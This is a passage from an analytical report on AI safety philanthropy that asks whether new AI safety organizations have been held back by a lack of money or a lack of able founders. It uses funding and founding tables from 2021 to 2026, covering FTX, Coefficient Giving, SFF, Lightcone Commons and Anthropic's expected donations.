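Right-of-center policy groups are the hardest case to interpret. Todd counted many of them among the groups Good Ventures had dropped, but Muehlhauser blamed a shortage of good projects rather than a shortage of money from other donors. Both could be right if potential founders knew that the largest donor was not interested and never looked for others. Good Ventures' change of mind in October 2025 provides a test. If its absence held founders back, new right-of-center groups and new groups working on digital minds should start to appear in 2026 and 2027. Some founders may still hesitate to start an organization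 that depends on a donor that has already left their field once.

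## Whether founding has followed the money since 2022

If a lack of money has stopped people from starting AI safety organizations, more should have started after budgets grew and fewer after they shrank, perhaps with a delay. If the field mainly lacks capable founders, budgets should have made much less difference. Testing this requires yearly figures for both funding and new organizations, and the available figures are poor.

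Stephen McAleese has done the most to collect data on AI safety funding and new organizations. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, covers grants by funder. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists organizations and their founding years. The table below combines these data with earlier figures from this report and later ones from Coefficient Giving and Manifund.

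| Year | Known philanthropic spending ($ million) | What the spending figure covers | New technical organizations | New policy and other organizations | All new organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | at least 30 | One Open Philanthropy grant and two gifts to the research institute MIRI | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 2022 | about 57 | FTX Future Fund up to August, and Open Philanthropy's technical grants | 14 | 4 | 16 |
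| 2023 | about 80 | Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund | 10 | 7 | 16 |
| 2024 | about 210 | Open Philanthropy's technical, security and field-building grants, and all of SFF | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 2025 | 566 | Manifund's thirteen funders | 5 by September | 2 by September | 7 by September |
| 2026 | 1,852 expected | The same thirteen funders | no count | no count | no count |

Three organizations are in both the technical and policy columns, but the total includes them only once. The table leaves out MIRI's advocacy work, which McAleese dates to 2024, because MIRI was founded in 2000.

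The spending figures cover different funders and different kinds of work, so they exaggerate the growth. The jump in 2024 comes partly from a broader definition. Open Philanthropy's technical grants rose much less, from about $25 million in the first nine months of 2023 to $40 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving has published consistent figures for technical safety, security and field-building from 2024 onward, which show $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026.

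The count of organizations also has gaps and at least one doubtful date. McAleese found candidates with Google searches and an AI research tool, then checked their websites. One reader thought the list left out dozens of organizations that do some safety work. It omits Leap Laboratories, which the Long-Term Future Fund paid to start in March 2023, and the Center for AI Policy, which has since closed. It lists Palisade Research under 2024, although the fund had already given it money by April 2023.

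Nobody has yet adequately counted how many AI safety organizations start each year. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* (2026) reports that a researcher working for MATS spent several weeks in spring 2026 trying to find every organization in the field and estimate its staff and spending. The researcher expected MATS to publish the results later that year. But the survey took place just before most of the new money arrived, so even a complete version could not show the effects of that money.

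### The FTX Future Fund in 2022

The Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022 and spent quickly. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) reports 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 AI grants worth $20 million. McAleese estimates that the AI total had reached $32 million by August. At that pace the fund would have given more than $60 million a year to AI safety, compared with the $46 million that McAleese estimates for Open Philanthropy in 2023.

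Little of this money seems to have paid for new AI safety organizations directly. The fund's regrantors, people it had given budgets to spend as they chose, made 60 of the 76 AI grants, and those 60 totaled $11 million. One grant of $5 million went to Ought, an existing organization, for its research assistant, Elicit. The other 59 averaged about $100,000. Across all causes, many of the regrantors' grants below $50,000 went to people who were studying or changing careers. One larger grant, of up to $490,000, paid for a summer course in AI safety for up to 100 students. Beckstead and colleagues described only some of the AI grants, and none of those was to start an AI safety organization.

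The staff were also disappointed with their open call as a way of finding founders. It took about twice as much of their time as they had hoped, and they thought their other work could be more than twice as valuable per hour. They had asked for projects that could start small and grow very large, but some applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars at once.

The fund therefore planned to recruit founders itself in the second half of 2022, and had started recruiting for a startup of its own design before FTX went bankrupt in November. The plan would have been the most useful experiment for distinguishing between the rival explanations, because the fund had plenty of money and was about to try active grantmaking as well.

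The number of new organizations rose from 11 in 2021 to 16 in 2022. But FTX's fund did not open until the end of February 2022, and some of the 16 must have been under way by then. Because founding takes time, organizations made possible by FTX might not have appeared until 2023, when its money was gone.

### The lean year that followed

In 2023 the number of new organizations stayed at 16. New technical organizations fell from 14 to 10, which looks like an effect of the collapse until one separates the kinds of organization on McAleese's list. The sorting below is rough, and a few cases could go either way:

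| Year | Nonprofits and independent projects | Companies | University groups | Government bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 2023 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025, to September | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

University groups account for the entire decline. A professor who starts a safety group already has a salary and an office, so the decline is weak evidence about seed grants. Nonprofits, which depend most on donors, increased from 8 to 12.

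One reason may be that money was less scarce in 2023 for larger projects than for the individuals who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. According to totals Manifund collected, SFF organized about $33 million in grants in 2023, compared with about $43 million in 2019 through 2022 combined. Jaan Tallinn's giving therefore replaced a good part of what FTX had been spending on AI safety.

SFF gave Apollo $882,000 in 2023, according to McAleese's funding overview, and Open Philanthropy gave it $1.5 million. The total of about $2.4 million was $1 million more than the funding gap Apollo had announced in May. So a team that both funders wanted to support could raise a full budget that year. Apollo's success doesn't show whether teams that only one funder wanted to support, or that would have asked FTX for money, could do the same.

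Counting organizations can also miss a change in their size. By September 2025, the median nonprofit from 2023 had about nine staff, and the median one from 2024 had three. Some of the difference is because the younger groups had had a year less to hire. But two of the 16 nonprofits and projects from 2024 had one person each, and each counts as much as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had 31 staff. METR was also not entirely new in 2023, because its team had previously worked inside the Alignment Research Center.

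### Why the yearly count cannot settle it

Whether founding has followed the money depends heavily on the delay assumed between funding and founding. With no delay, founding should have fallen in 2023, but it didn't. With a one-year delay, it should have fallen in 2024, but it rose by more than half. With a two-year delay, the figures fit rather well. The career grants and courses that FTX paid for in 2022 would have helped produce the 25 organizations founded in 2024, and its collapse would have reduced the number founded in 2025.

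The count for 2025 looks low. When a reader asked whether growth was slowing, McAleese replied that it was only September and the rest of the year's organizations were still to come. That explains only part of the shortfall, because seven organizations in about eight months is still only 10 or 11 a year. Very young organizations are also harder to find and may have no website yet. With only four complete years of data, almost any theory can be made to fit if the delay between funding and founding is chosen afterwards.

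The list also seems to omit many organizations that failed. Of its 53 technical organizations that started in 2021 or later, McAleese marks only one as closed, a research group at New York University. It is hard to believe that so few young organizations failed. A search of current websites in 2025 would mostly have found survivors, and it would have missed more of the older failures than the recent ones.

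Suppose that 15 percent of new organizations close each year and leave no record. The 11 survivors from 2021 would then imply that about 21 had started that year, compared with 26 in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 29 in 2024. Founding would have grown by only about 40 percent between 2021 and 2024, while the raw count more than doubled. It would also have dipped in 2023, as the money explanation predicts. The 15 percent is invented, but a plausible number of missing failures is enough to reverse the result for 2023, the lean year. *Map of AI Safety v2*, a guide to the field on AISafety.com, includes a "graveyard" for discontinued projects. Adding opening and closing dates for every project in it would improve the count more than another list of active groups would.

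Rising public interest in AI could also have hidden the effect of FTX's collapse. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX went bankrupt. The number of new policy and other organizations rose from 4 in 2022 to 7 in 2023, and those 7 included the protest group PauseAI and two government institutes. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. This interest would probably have brought in new founders even if philanthropic budgets had stayed the same. If FTX's money had still been available, founders might have started many more than 16 organizations in 2023.

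McAleese's staff figures are a little more informative. In 2022, McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked on technical AI safety, and the model from that time predicted 484 for 2025. The later count found about 620, though a better search may explain some of the difference. Still, the field doesn't seem to have grown more slowly after FTX collapsed than people had expected before the collapse.

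### Companies as a comparison

Companies need founders just as nonprofits do, but they can raise money from investors. If founders were plentiful and only donor money was scarce, companies should have multiplied in 2023 while nonprofits stagnated. McAleese's list instead has one new company that year and 12 new nonprofits or independent projects. Both kinds grew in 2024. The list has 43 nonprofits and independent projects founded from 2021 to 2024, and 10 companies.

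This is evidence against a shortage of donors' money being the whole explanation, but McAleese's list is probably much less complete for companies than for nonprofits. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) names four companies that raised large rounds in early 2026: LMArena, Goodfire, WitnessAI and Fiddler AI. Of these, McAleese lists only Goodfire. New Market Pitch, a commercial website, uses a different definition, which includes firms that sell monitoring and testing tools to businesses. Many of those firms may have no particular interest in catastrophic risk, so their founders might never have considered starting an AI safety nonprofit.

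Investors' money has grown in much the same way as philanthropic money. New Market Pitch reports nine rounds in early 2026 averaging $48.8 million, up from $25 million in 2025. The three largest took 81.5 percent of the total. These rounds mostly show that investors were willing to pay more for a few companies they already liked. Without a reliable count of new companies, we cannot tell whether more people were founding them.

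Goodfire and Transluce make a better comparison, because both started in 2024 and work on interpretability. By September 2025 Goodfire, a company, had 29 staff, while Transluce, a nonprofit, had 15. Investors may have let Goodfire hire faster than donors would have. Goodfire may also have chosen to grow faster.

Some organizations could not have raised money from investors. In an interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger said that safety infrastructure such as Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger runs Redwood's main funder, so he has a reason to think so, but much of Redwood's research benefits everyone and is hard to sell. For work like this, the number of companies is weak evidence of whether founders are available.

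The comparison has also become harder to make. Apollo and Luthien both switched to a for-profit form in 2026, so some founders who once depended on donors now count as company founders. Philanthropists also invest in companies. Coefficient Giving explained in October 2026 that by default it donates its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient Giving expects to have made hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of such investments by the end of 2027, according to the charity's page, which Manifund cites.

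### The growth of 2025 and 2026

The increase in funding since 2024 should be a much better test of whether founding follows money, because it is far larger than any change in funding that FTX caused. But most of the organizations it may produce have not had time to appear.

The money available in 2026 is less than Coefficient Giving's headline figure of $1 billion, which counts commitments, some of them lasting several years. Redwood's $70 million covers two years and Epoch AI's $68 million covers three. Berger expected Coefficient Giving to give away about $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, and The Next Web (2026) reports that roughly half of that is for global health charities recommended by GiveWell. That would leave about $1 billion for AI safety, biosecurity, farm animals and everything else. Multi-year commitments are one likely reason this remainder is hard to reconcile with the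 $1 billion in commitments.

Two new organizations, Geoffrey Irving's alignment group Resolution and Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians, received $170 million between them, or 17 percent of $1 billion. The same money would have paid for about 110 seed grants the size of Apollo's. Funding for new organizations could therefore grow in step with total funding while the number of new organizations barely rises.

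Coefficient Giving's publicly listed grants point in the same direction. Its main AI fund lists 189 grants in 2025, averaging $1.7 million, and 75 so far in 2026, averaging $3.2 million. More 2026 grants will appear later, and the database omits Resolution's grant, which would raise the average further.

As part of its new effort, Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders, on September 9, 2026. It offers $200,000 to $2 million for the earliest stage, $2 million to $20 million for a seed grant, and up to $200 million or more for expansion. Coefficient Giving thinks many of the best candidates now work at leading AI companies. If it is right, they will need time to resign, find colleagues and set up a legal entity, so few of their organizations will exist before 2027.

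Results from other programs are hard to interpret. Halcyon Futures says it has helped launch 30 organizations and companies, but it doesn't say when, and the total includes some in cybersecurity and biosecurity. BlueDot's five-day incubator has had 50 participants, who have raised more than $10 million in outside funding, but this counts people rather than organizations, and some might have raised the money without the program.

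Small projects can still run short of money. In July 2026, grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, distributed $1 million among 33 projects. It received 581 applications, and its reviewers endorsed 91. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from that round, although Manifund doesn't report how many were new organizations or found money elsewhere. The grants averaged about $30,000, so 58 more of that size would have cost less than $2 million, or about 0.1% of what the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026.

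If money was the main limit, a good count for 2026 and 2027 should show well over 25 new organizations a year, including many that don't come from established researchers. If the number stays near 25 while budgets triple, the case that founders are scarce will look much stronger. Slow or cautious grantmaking could produce the same result, so the count would also need to include people who applied for funding and were rejected.

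### Money expected from Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026, which could eventually increase AI safety funding far more than Coefficient Giving's expansion has. It sold shares at $83 each, and its total value was about $1.5 trillion. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what the company, its employees and its founders plan to give away:

| Source | Estimated value | What stands between the money and a grantee |
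|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company has announced no timetable for grants |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | about $70 billion | Most holders may be unable to sell for up to 180 days |
| The seven founders' pledges of 80 percent of their shares | $112 billion | The pledges are not binding, and the founders may be unable to sell for up to 365 days |

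The first two values are based on the November 23 share price of $87.64, and the third on the $83 price at which the shares were first sold. All three change with the share price, and the first two lost about $12 billion between November 19 and November 23.

Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. Employees have a stronger incentive to give because the company matches donated shares three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. But many employees use donor-advised funds, which let donors take the tax deduction now and choose a charity later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money could stay in them for years.

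By late November there were no public reports of an independent AI safety research group receiving shares from the listing. Anthropic had committed $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and other local causes. It also gave $40 million during 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes counts that gift as policy spending, and it came from the company rather than from the new charitable money.

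*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) found that nonprofits were not counting on receiving money soon. Many of the likely donors also care about global health, animal welfare and other causes. If the fund and the employees' shares are worth $144 billion and pay out evenly over ten years, 1 percent for AI safety would be $144 million a year, only 8 percent of what the field's funders expect to give in 2026. A 10 percent share would be $1.4 billion a year and would nearly double the field's budget.

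Some organizations may also refuse available funding. According to Manifund, Astralis accepts nothing from the large AI companies or their employees. A group that tests Anthropic's models has reason to be careful about its donors.

Coefficient Giving is already preparing for more donors, reasoning that money now is worth more than money in two years because organizations need time to hire and plan. EA Funds makes a similar case in its announcement of the Transformative AI Fund, citing Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who argues that the next 12 to 18 months will largely decide whether the field is big enough in time. If organizations do need a year or two before they can use large grants, waiting for the money to arrive would waste much of its value.

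The field risks expanding in anticipation of donors who never come. Before the listing, one participant in a forum discussion compared the situation to 2022, when people quit jobs to start AI safety projects because FTX had made money plentiful. After FTX collapsed, more people were competing for roughly the old budget, and the funding bar was higher than before FTX arrived. The commenter guessed that hundreds of people might have made decisions they regretted, but had no good way to estimate the number. McAleese notes that many grants made after August 11, 2022 had to be returned during the bankruptcy.

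Anthropic's shares trade on a public market, and its fund already owns 5 percent of the company, so the money is much less likely to disappear suddenly. Timing is the more ordinary risk. A new organization that gets a one-year seed grant in December 2026 will need a renewal by December 2027. Anthropic's employees will all be free to give by about mid-May, but some of its founders' shares may remain locked up until November 18. That could leave the organization a few weeks to win a grant from donors who have not yet chosen any recipients. A two-year seed grant from an existing funder would cost more at the start, but the organization could then survive if the new donors were slow or chose other causes.

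## Whether able founders are turned away, put off or absent

Few new organizations will appear if funders reject good founders, if good founders never apply because they doubt they will get the money, or if hardly anyone is able to found one. Each case should leave a different pattern:

| What to look at | Founders are turned away | Founders are put off | Founders are absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals for new organizations | Many good ones | Few | Few good ones |
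| A funder gets more staff or money | More new grantees of the same quality | Little change at first | Larger grants to people it already knows |
| A funder publishes a clear, fast offer | Little change in who applies | Good applicants who had never applied before | Mostly weak applicants |
| A recruiter goes looking | Finds people with rejected proposals | Finds capable people in other jobs | Finds almost nobody |

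All three can happen in the same year to different people. Funders have much of the information needed to tell these explanations apart, but they rarely publish how many people asked for money to start an organization or how reviewers rated them.

### Applications and awards

We can infer very little from a low acceptance rate about how many good founders a funder turns away. Suppose one funder gets 100 proposals for new organizations, of which 20 are good, and has money for 10. Even if it picks only good ones, it accepts 10 percent and turns away half of the good founders. Another funder gets 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good, and funds those 10. It accepts 1 percent and turns away no good founders.

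The blogger Scott Alexander runs ACX Grants, which supports projects of all kinds. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the program funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6 percent. Many of the rejected applications had great ideas, but the program couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, had conflicts of interest or had run out of money. Some good ideas didn't match its approach to grantmaking, and a few applicants seemed to be suffering from delusions fed by chatbots. The rejection rate therefore reflects more than a shortage of money.

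The acceptance rate among shortlisted proposals is more informative than the overall rate. UK AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It funded less than 8 percent of all applications but 59 percent of those it shortlisted. If the first screening was reliable, only about 41 serious proposals were rejected. These were research projects, though, so the figures are weak evidence about founders.

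Rejections at different funders also overlap. Habryka (2026) says in *Lightcone Commons* that his new platform imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. A founder who had applied to all three could therefore appear in four sets of figures.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes closer to what we need because it mostly supports organizations. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 recommendations worth $34.33 million, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the money at 86 percent. The median recommendation was about $240,000. Eight were for $1 million or more, all to existing organizations. The announcement doesn't give the number of applicants, so we can't tell how many founders asked for a comparable sum and didn't get it.

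More than a quarter of the money, about $9.7 million, came as matching pledges, which an organization receives only if it also raises money from other donors. SFF wanted its grantees to depend less on one source. But a founder with no other donors yet will find a matching pledge much harder to use than an established group will.

Whether an application is funded can also depend on who reads it. SFF had three panels of recommenders that year, and 30 of the 88 recommendations each came from a single panel. These 30 averaged about $150,000, compared with about $510,000 for the rest. If SFF had used only one of these panels, many of the 30 would have received nothing.

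This somewhat overstates the disagreement. Two of the panels had a special theme, fairness or freedom, although SFF says that recommenders often crossed those boundaries. A panel with a limited budget may also like a project but rank others above it. Even so, some organizations were clearly good enough for one group of evaluators but not for another, and new founders have probably failed to get funding for the same reason.

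### What happened when Open Philanthropy asked for proposals

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, with about $40 million to spend over five months. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* describes the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. Applicants, including those seeking seed funding, needed to write only 300 words to start.

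Researchers wanted funding for technical safety work in 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported more than 200 technical safety grants totaling $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, and partly credited the call for the increase. In a late 2025 advertisement for a *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, Coefficient Giving wrote that researchers had shown substantial interest all year and that it had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals because it had too few grantmakers. This fits what Julian Hazell saw on the governance team.

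So Open Philanthropy was turning away some promising work, and a clear offer attracted more. But a researcher can respond to such an offer without leaving a university job, while a founder usually has to quit theirs. Berger did not say how many people applied or how many of the grants started organizations. The average grant was below $800,000, about half of Apollo's seed grant.

Some founders may fail because nobody at the funder understands their plan. One critic, commenting on Mendel's post about technical grantmaking, wrote that most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers lack a detailed technical picture of the hardest parts of alignment. The critic thought Coefficient Giving could fund work on those parts but mostly doesn't. People who raise the problem with grantmakers usually want money for a particular project, which gives the grantmakers reason to discount what they say. The critic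 guessed that one grantmaker with the right background might double the amount of really well-directed money. SFF does support some of this work, and in 2025 it recommended about $244,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network, which works on alignment theory.

Following rejected founders for a few years would help show whether funders turn away able ones, because able founders should sometimes succeed elsewhere. The research group Timaeus is a partial example. The work behind it uses singular learning theory to study how training shapes a model, and in 2023 Hobbhahn named that work as something he would give at least $500,000. Lightspeed Grants and SFF both supported Timaeus that year, and Open Philanthropy later recommended two grants totaling $1,557,000. Timaeus got the money, but it had to combine several funders. A founder who gave up after a first small grant would leave no record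 of later grants like these.

### How Lightcone Commons could change who gets rejected

Lightcone Commons tries to make one enthusiastic evaluator enough to get a project funded. Each evaluator ranks the projects they would fund and the amounts, and each funder decides which evaluators to trust and how much. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the amount both would give in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $10 million wants to give a new organization $100,000, and another with $5 million wants to give it $150,000. They share the first $100,000, with the first funder paying about $67,000 and the second about $33,000. The second funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

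The founder gets $150,000, the higher of the two amounts. No funder can block another's choice or reduce the grant by giving the project nothing. This should help unusual founders who divide opinion, but it also makes it easier for a harmful project to find a backer.

Habryka also dropped one of SFF's entry requirements. SFF normally guarantees an evaluation only to applications that one of its part-time grantmakers has approved for an early grant, called a speculation grant. Recommenders can admit other applications, but a founder who knows none of the grantmakers or recommenders starts at a disadvantage.

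Evaluators will still have little time for each application. Habryka tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work at the start. If the platform gets as many applications as Lightspeed's 600 and an evaluator tries to read them all, those hours allow four or five minutes for each. Evaluators may read only applications in fields they know, which would give them more time for each one but mean that fewer evaluators read any given founder's application.

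Recommendations for the first round were due around October 22, 2026, but no results seem to be public yet. A useful report would include the number of proposals for new organizations and the number that at least one evaluator wanted to fund.

### When founders and funders wait for each other

Hobbhahn's "stand-off" could produce a shortage of applicants even if there were plenty of capable founders and money. Suppose 20 capable people would each leave their jobs if they thought they had at least a 50 percent chance of a seed grant, and a funder would assign staff to seed grants if it expected at least ten good proposals.

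If all 20 people think the chance is 20 percent, none of them apply. The funder receives no good proposals and assigns its staff to renewals, so the chance stays low. If they all think the chance is 60 percent, they all apply, and the funder has good reason to keep staff on seed grants. In the first case, the funder could honestly report that it gets no promising applications, as Muehlhauser did about most of the gaps he listed.

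The funder can end this stand-off with less risk than the founders can. If the funder publishes an offer and nobody good replies, it loses some staff time, whereas a founder who resigns too early loses a salary. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call suggests that such offers work for researchers. The FTX Future Fund's call drew fewer new founders than the fund had hoped, but it gave them only three weeks to respond.

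Founders would also find it hard to predict how much money will be available. SFF expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.33 million. It had exceeded its estimate in 2024 too, and Lightcone Commons now expects its first round to be about twice as large as it first announced. Past totals would not have helped much either, since SFF's yearly total fell from $20 million in 2021 to $16 million in 2022 and then rose to $33 million, according to figures Longterm Wiki copied from SFF's website. Funders have good reason to announce less than they may give, because a broken promise could leave a new organization unable to pay its staff. But a founder who believed the announcements would have expected too little money each time.

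Larger uncertainties about funding remain in 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of money depended on two companies going public. Anthropic has since done so, but its new donors have hardly begun to give. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI, so such a crash could hit both old and new donors.

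A commenter on Chen's questions passed on Claude's estimate of 10 percent. If that is about right, a crash should worry a founder less than the ordinary risk of not getting a renewal. A crash would also put researchers and engineers out of well-paid jobs, so donors who still had money might find it easier to recruit founders.

### What funders ask of a new founder

Luthien's complaint about slow grant cycles was about the time between applying and getting an answer. Recent calls set these targets:

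| Call | Work to apply | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance, closed January 2026 | Up to an hour, then two to six hours if invited to continue | Three weeks after each stage, followed by an investigation |
| Lightcone Commons, first round, closed August 2026 | Four questions | About two months after the deadline, and up to another month for the money |
| Astralis and Macroscopic, middle powers, closed October 2026 | Under an hour | Eight weeks at most |

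Applying to any of these takes less than a day, so paperwork alone is unlikely to put off many serious founders. thezvi's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* lists four application questions, which cover the work, the use of the money, the people involved and the logistics. Waiting is a bigger problem, because a founder who missed the August deadline by a few days would hear in late January, about five months later, unless one of the platform's few direct grantors stepped in. Astralis Foundation promises a much faster answer in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that offers mostly $100,000 to $2 million for work on countries other than the United States and China. Hazell, who drafted the call, had seen proposals wait too long at his previous employer.

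The conditions of a funding call can deter founders more than the application form does. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, Coefficient Giving told applicants that new organizations with several objectives would "typically be out of scope". It preferred research projects at established institutions, led by people with a record of good research. It also assessed each applicant's past success, strategic judgment, plan for reducing catastrophic risk, awareness of what could go wrong and cost-effectiveness. Someone who had built a good company but never worked on AI policy could reasonably have concluded that the call was not meant for them.

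Muehlhauser's team ran this call. When he told readers in December 2025 that too few promising applications were arriving, his team's main public invitation was discouraging one kind of founder. But it allowed new organizations with a single, well-defined project, and organizations to fill most of the gaps on his list could have started that way. Applicants without a track record could also apply if their project was promising enough. The conditions probably put off some ambitious generalists, but they can't explain why nobody proposed a router to stop the theft of model weights.

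Funders also have a good reason to ask so much, because an AI safety group has no customers to tell it that its work is useless. But they could ask for less before a small first grant and more before a renewal. In January 2026 Coefficient Giving closed the call so that its staff would have more time to find and fill gaps themselves. It expected to open others but hadn't decided when.

Coefficient Giving has since opened Project Tailwind, which offers founders large sums and does not require them to already run an organization. If it attracts many good applicants its recruiters had never met, the earlier shortage was partly due to able founders being put off. Mostly weak applications would support the view that able founders are absent.

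### What incubators could tell us

An incubator sees people earlier than a funder does, often before they have a finished plan or a co-founder. To provide useful evidence, it would have to report how many people applied, how many it accepted, how many started an organization, and how many of those organizations raised money and still existed a year or two later.

Suppose 200 people apply to an incubator, it accepts 20, ten start organizations and six raise money. If the staff thought only 20 applicants were good enough, able founders are scarce. If they thought 60 were, the incubator is turning able founders away for lack of places. If all ten organizations are good but only two raise money instead of six, funders are the constraint.

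Halcyon Futures' 30 launches and the $10 million that BlueDot's participants have raised are results from the end of this process. Without knowing how many people applied or dropped out, we can't use these figures to choose between the explanations. Some of the founders would also have started without help. An incubator could check this by comparing how often applicants it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected went on to found organizations. If the rates were equal, the program would be selecting founders without increasing their number.

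AI safety funders have not always put much money into this kind of test. In 2025, SFF recommended $74,000 for Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organizations, and $53,000 for Seldon Labs, which supports AI safety startups. Together, these recommendations made up 0.4 percent of the round. A different panel of recommenders backed each program, and the other two panels gave it nothing. Those panels may have thought the program was weak, or expected other funders to pay.

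### Recruiting a founder, step by step

In active grantmaking the funder starts without a proposal. Muehlhauser's account and the tasks that MATS lists for fellows on Coefficient Giving's technical team suggest roughly these steps:

1. A grantmaker picks a problem and interviews experts to judge how important, neglected and solvable it is.
2. The grantmaker sketches a project that would help, and looks for someone to lead it.
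3. The grantmaker persuades that person to take it on, and together they reshape the project around the founder's strengths and views.
4. The funder makes a first grant, and the founder leaves their job and hires a team.
5. After a year or two the funder decides whether to renew or enlarge the grant.

Finding and persuading a founder can fail at any step before the grant, and then the funder has spent a lot of time and moved no money. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical team granted about $29,000 per hour of work. At that rate, spending 300 hours on one founder would have meant putting off about $8.7 million in ordinary grants. That is worth doing only if the new organization does a great deal of good or can later use much more money.

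Berger wrote that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were far above its funding bar, but became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less incubated the organization. In March 2026 he was willing to let AI giving grow slowly that year if the time went into organizations that could expand in 2027 and 2028. The amount committed grew quickly anyway.

Berger was judging his own staff's work. Recruiting also creates a bias, because a grantmaker who has spent months designing a project and persuading someone to run it will find it hard to turn the proposal down. Berger warned, too, against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost as subcontractors. A founder who disagrees with the funder's plan may be the better judge of what the field needs, but would be less likely to be asked to run the project.

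The public examples differ in how much the funder contributed. Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians is close to the full process, although it is too new to have results. Theorem is an intermediate case because Jason Gross had already applied for a small grant when Mendel encouraged a larger plan. Coefficient Giving notes that Theorem began as a research nonprofit and later became a startup. Outside AI, Berger points to Ed Scott, a donor who helped start the think tank Center for Global Development. Muehlhauser has claimed several successes in AI governance without naming them.

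A count of proposals for new organizations would have missed Gross, because he would have appeared in the data as a researcher who wanted some computing resources. Some of the individuals whom the Long-Term Future Fund nearly funded in 2023 may have been like him. A funder could easily look for such people by asking everyone who applies for a small research grant what they would do with ten times the money.

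If recruiting regularly turns researchers into founders, then part of the founder shortage comes from how funders use their staff. To judge this, we would need to know how often recruiters fail and what the recruits would have done otherwise. Theorem's two founders credit Mendel's grant with raising their ambitions, but their testimony doesn't show how many others would respond the same way.

### Founders and grantmakers come from the same pool

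Besides taking hours, recruiting founders occupies people who might otherwise become founders themselves. Coefficient Giving wants grantmakers with technical knowledge, good judgment and the initiative to push large, vague projects forward. Mendel was a research scientist at Apollo before he became a grantmaker. He has written that his team looks for people who could succeed in a research career, and that most of them don't want to leave research.

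Suppose someone could either found one organization or spend three years as a grantmaker who helps start two a year. If none of those six would have started otherwise, grantmaking produces five more organizations than founding. If five of the six would have started anyway, each choice adds one organization. The comparison also depends on whether the founders leave useful jobs and whether this person's own organization would have been unusually good.

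Hazell, who was urging more people to become grantmakers, thought that founding and scaling very ambitious organizations was probably even more neglected. This view counts for more because it went against the case he was making. He didn't think it settled the choice for everyone, since some good founders would make poor grantmakers. He thought it might be a close call for someone who could either start an organization or take a senior job at a funder.

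Grantmaking and founding also compete with AI companies for people. Coefficient Giving advertised starting pay of up to about $287,000 for a senior program officer on its technical team. Berger wrote that some of the people it wants could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company, and that they think this work is about as useful. He was considering higher pay for his own staff and expected to help other AI safety organizations offer more too. If higher pay only moves people between grantmaking and founding, the number of new organizations may barely change. It would help more if higher pay drew people out of the AI companies, or if grantmakers recruited founders from outside the field.
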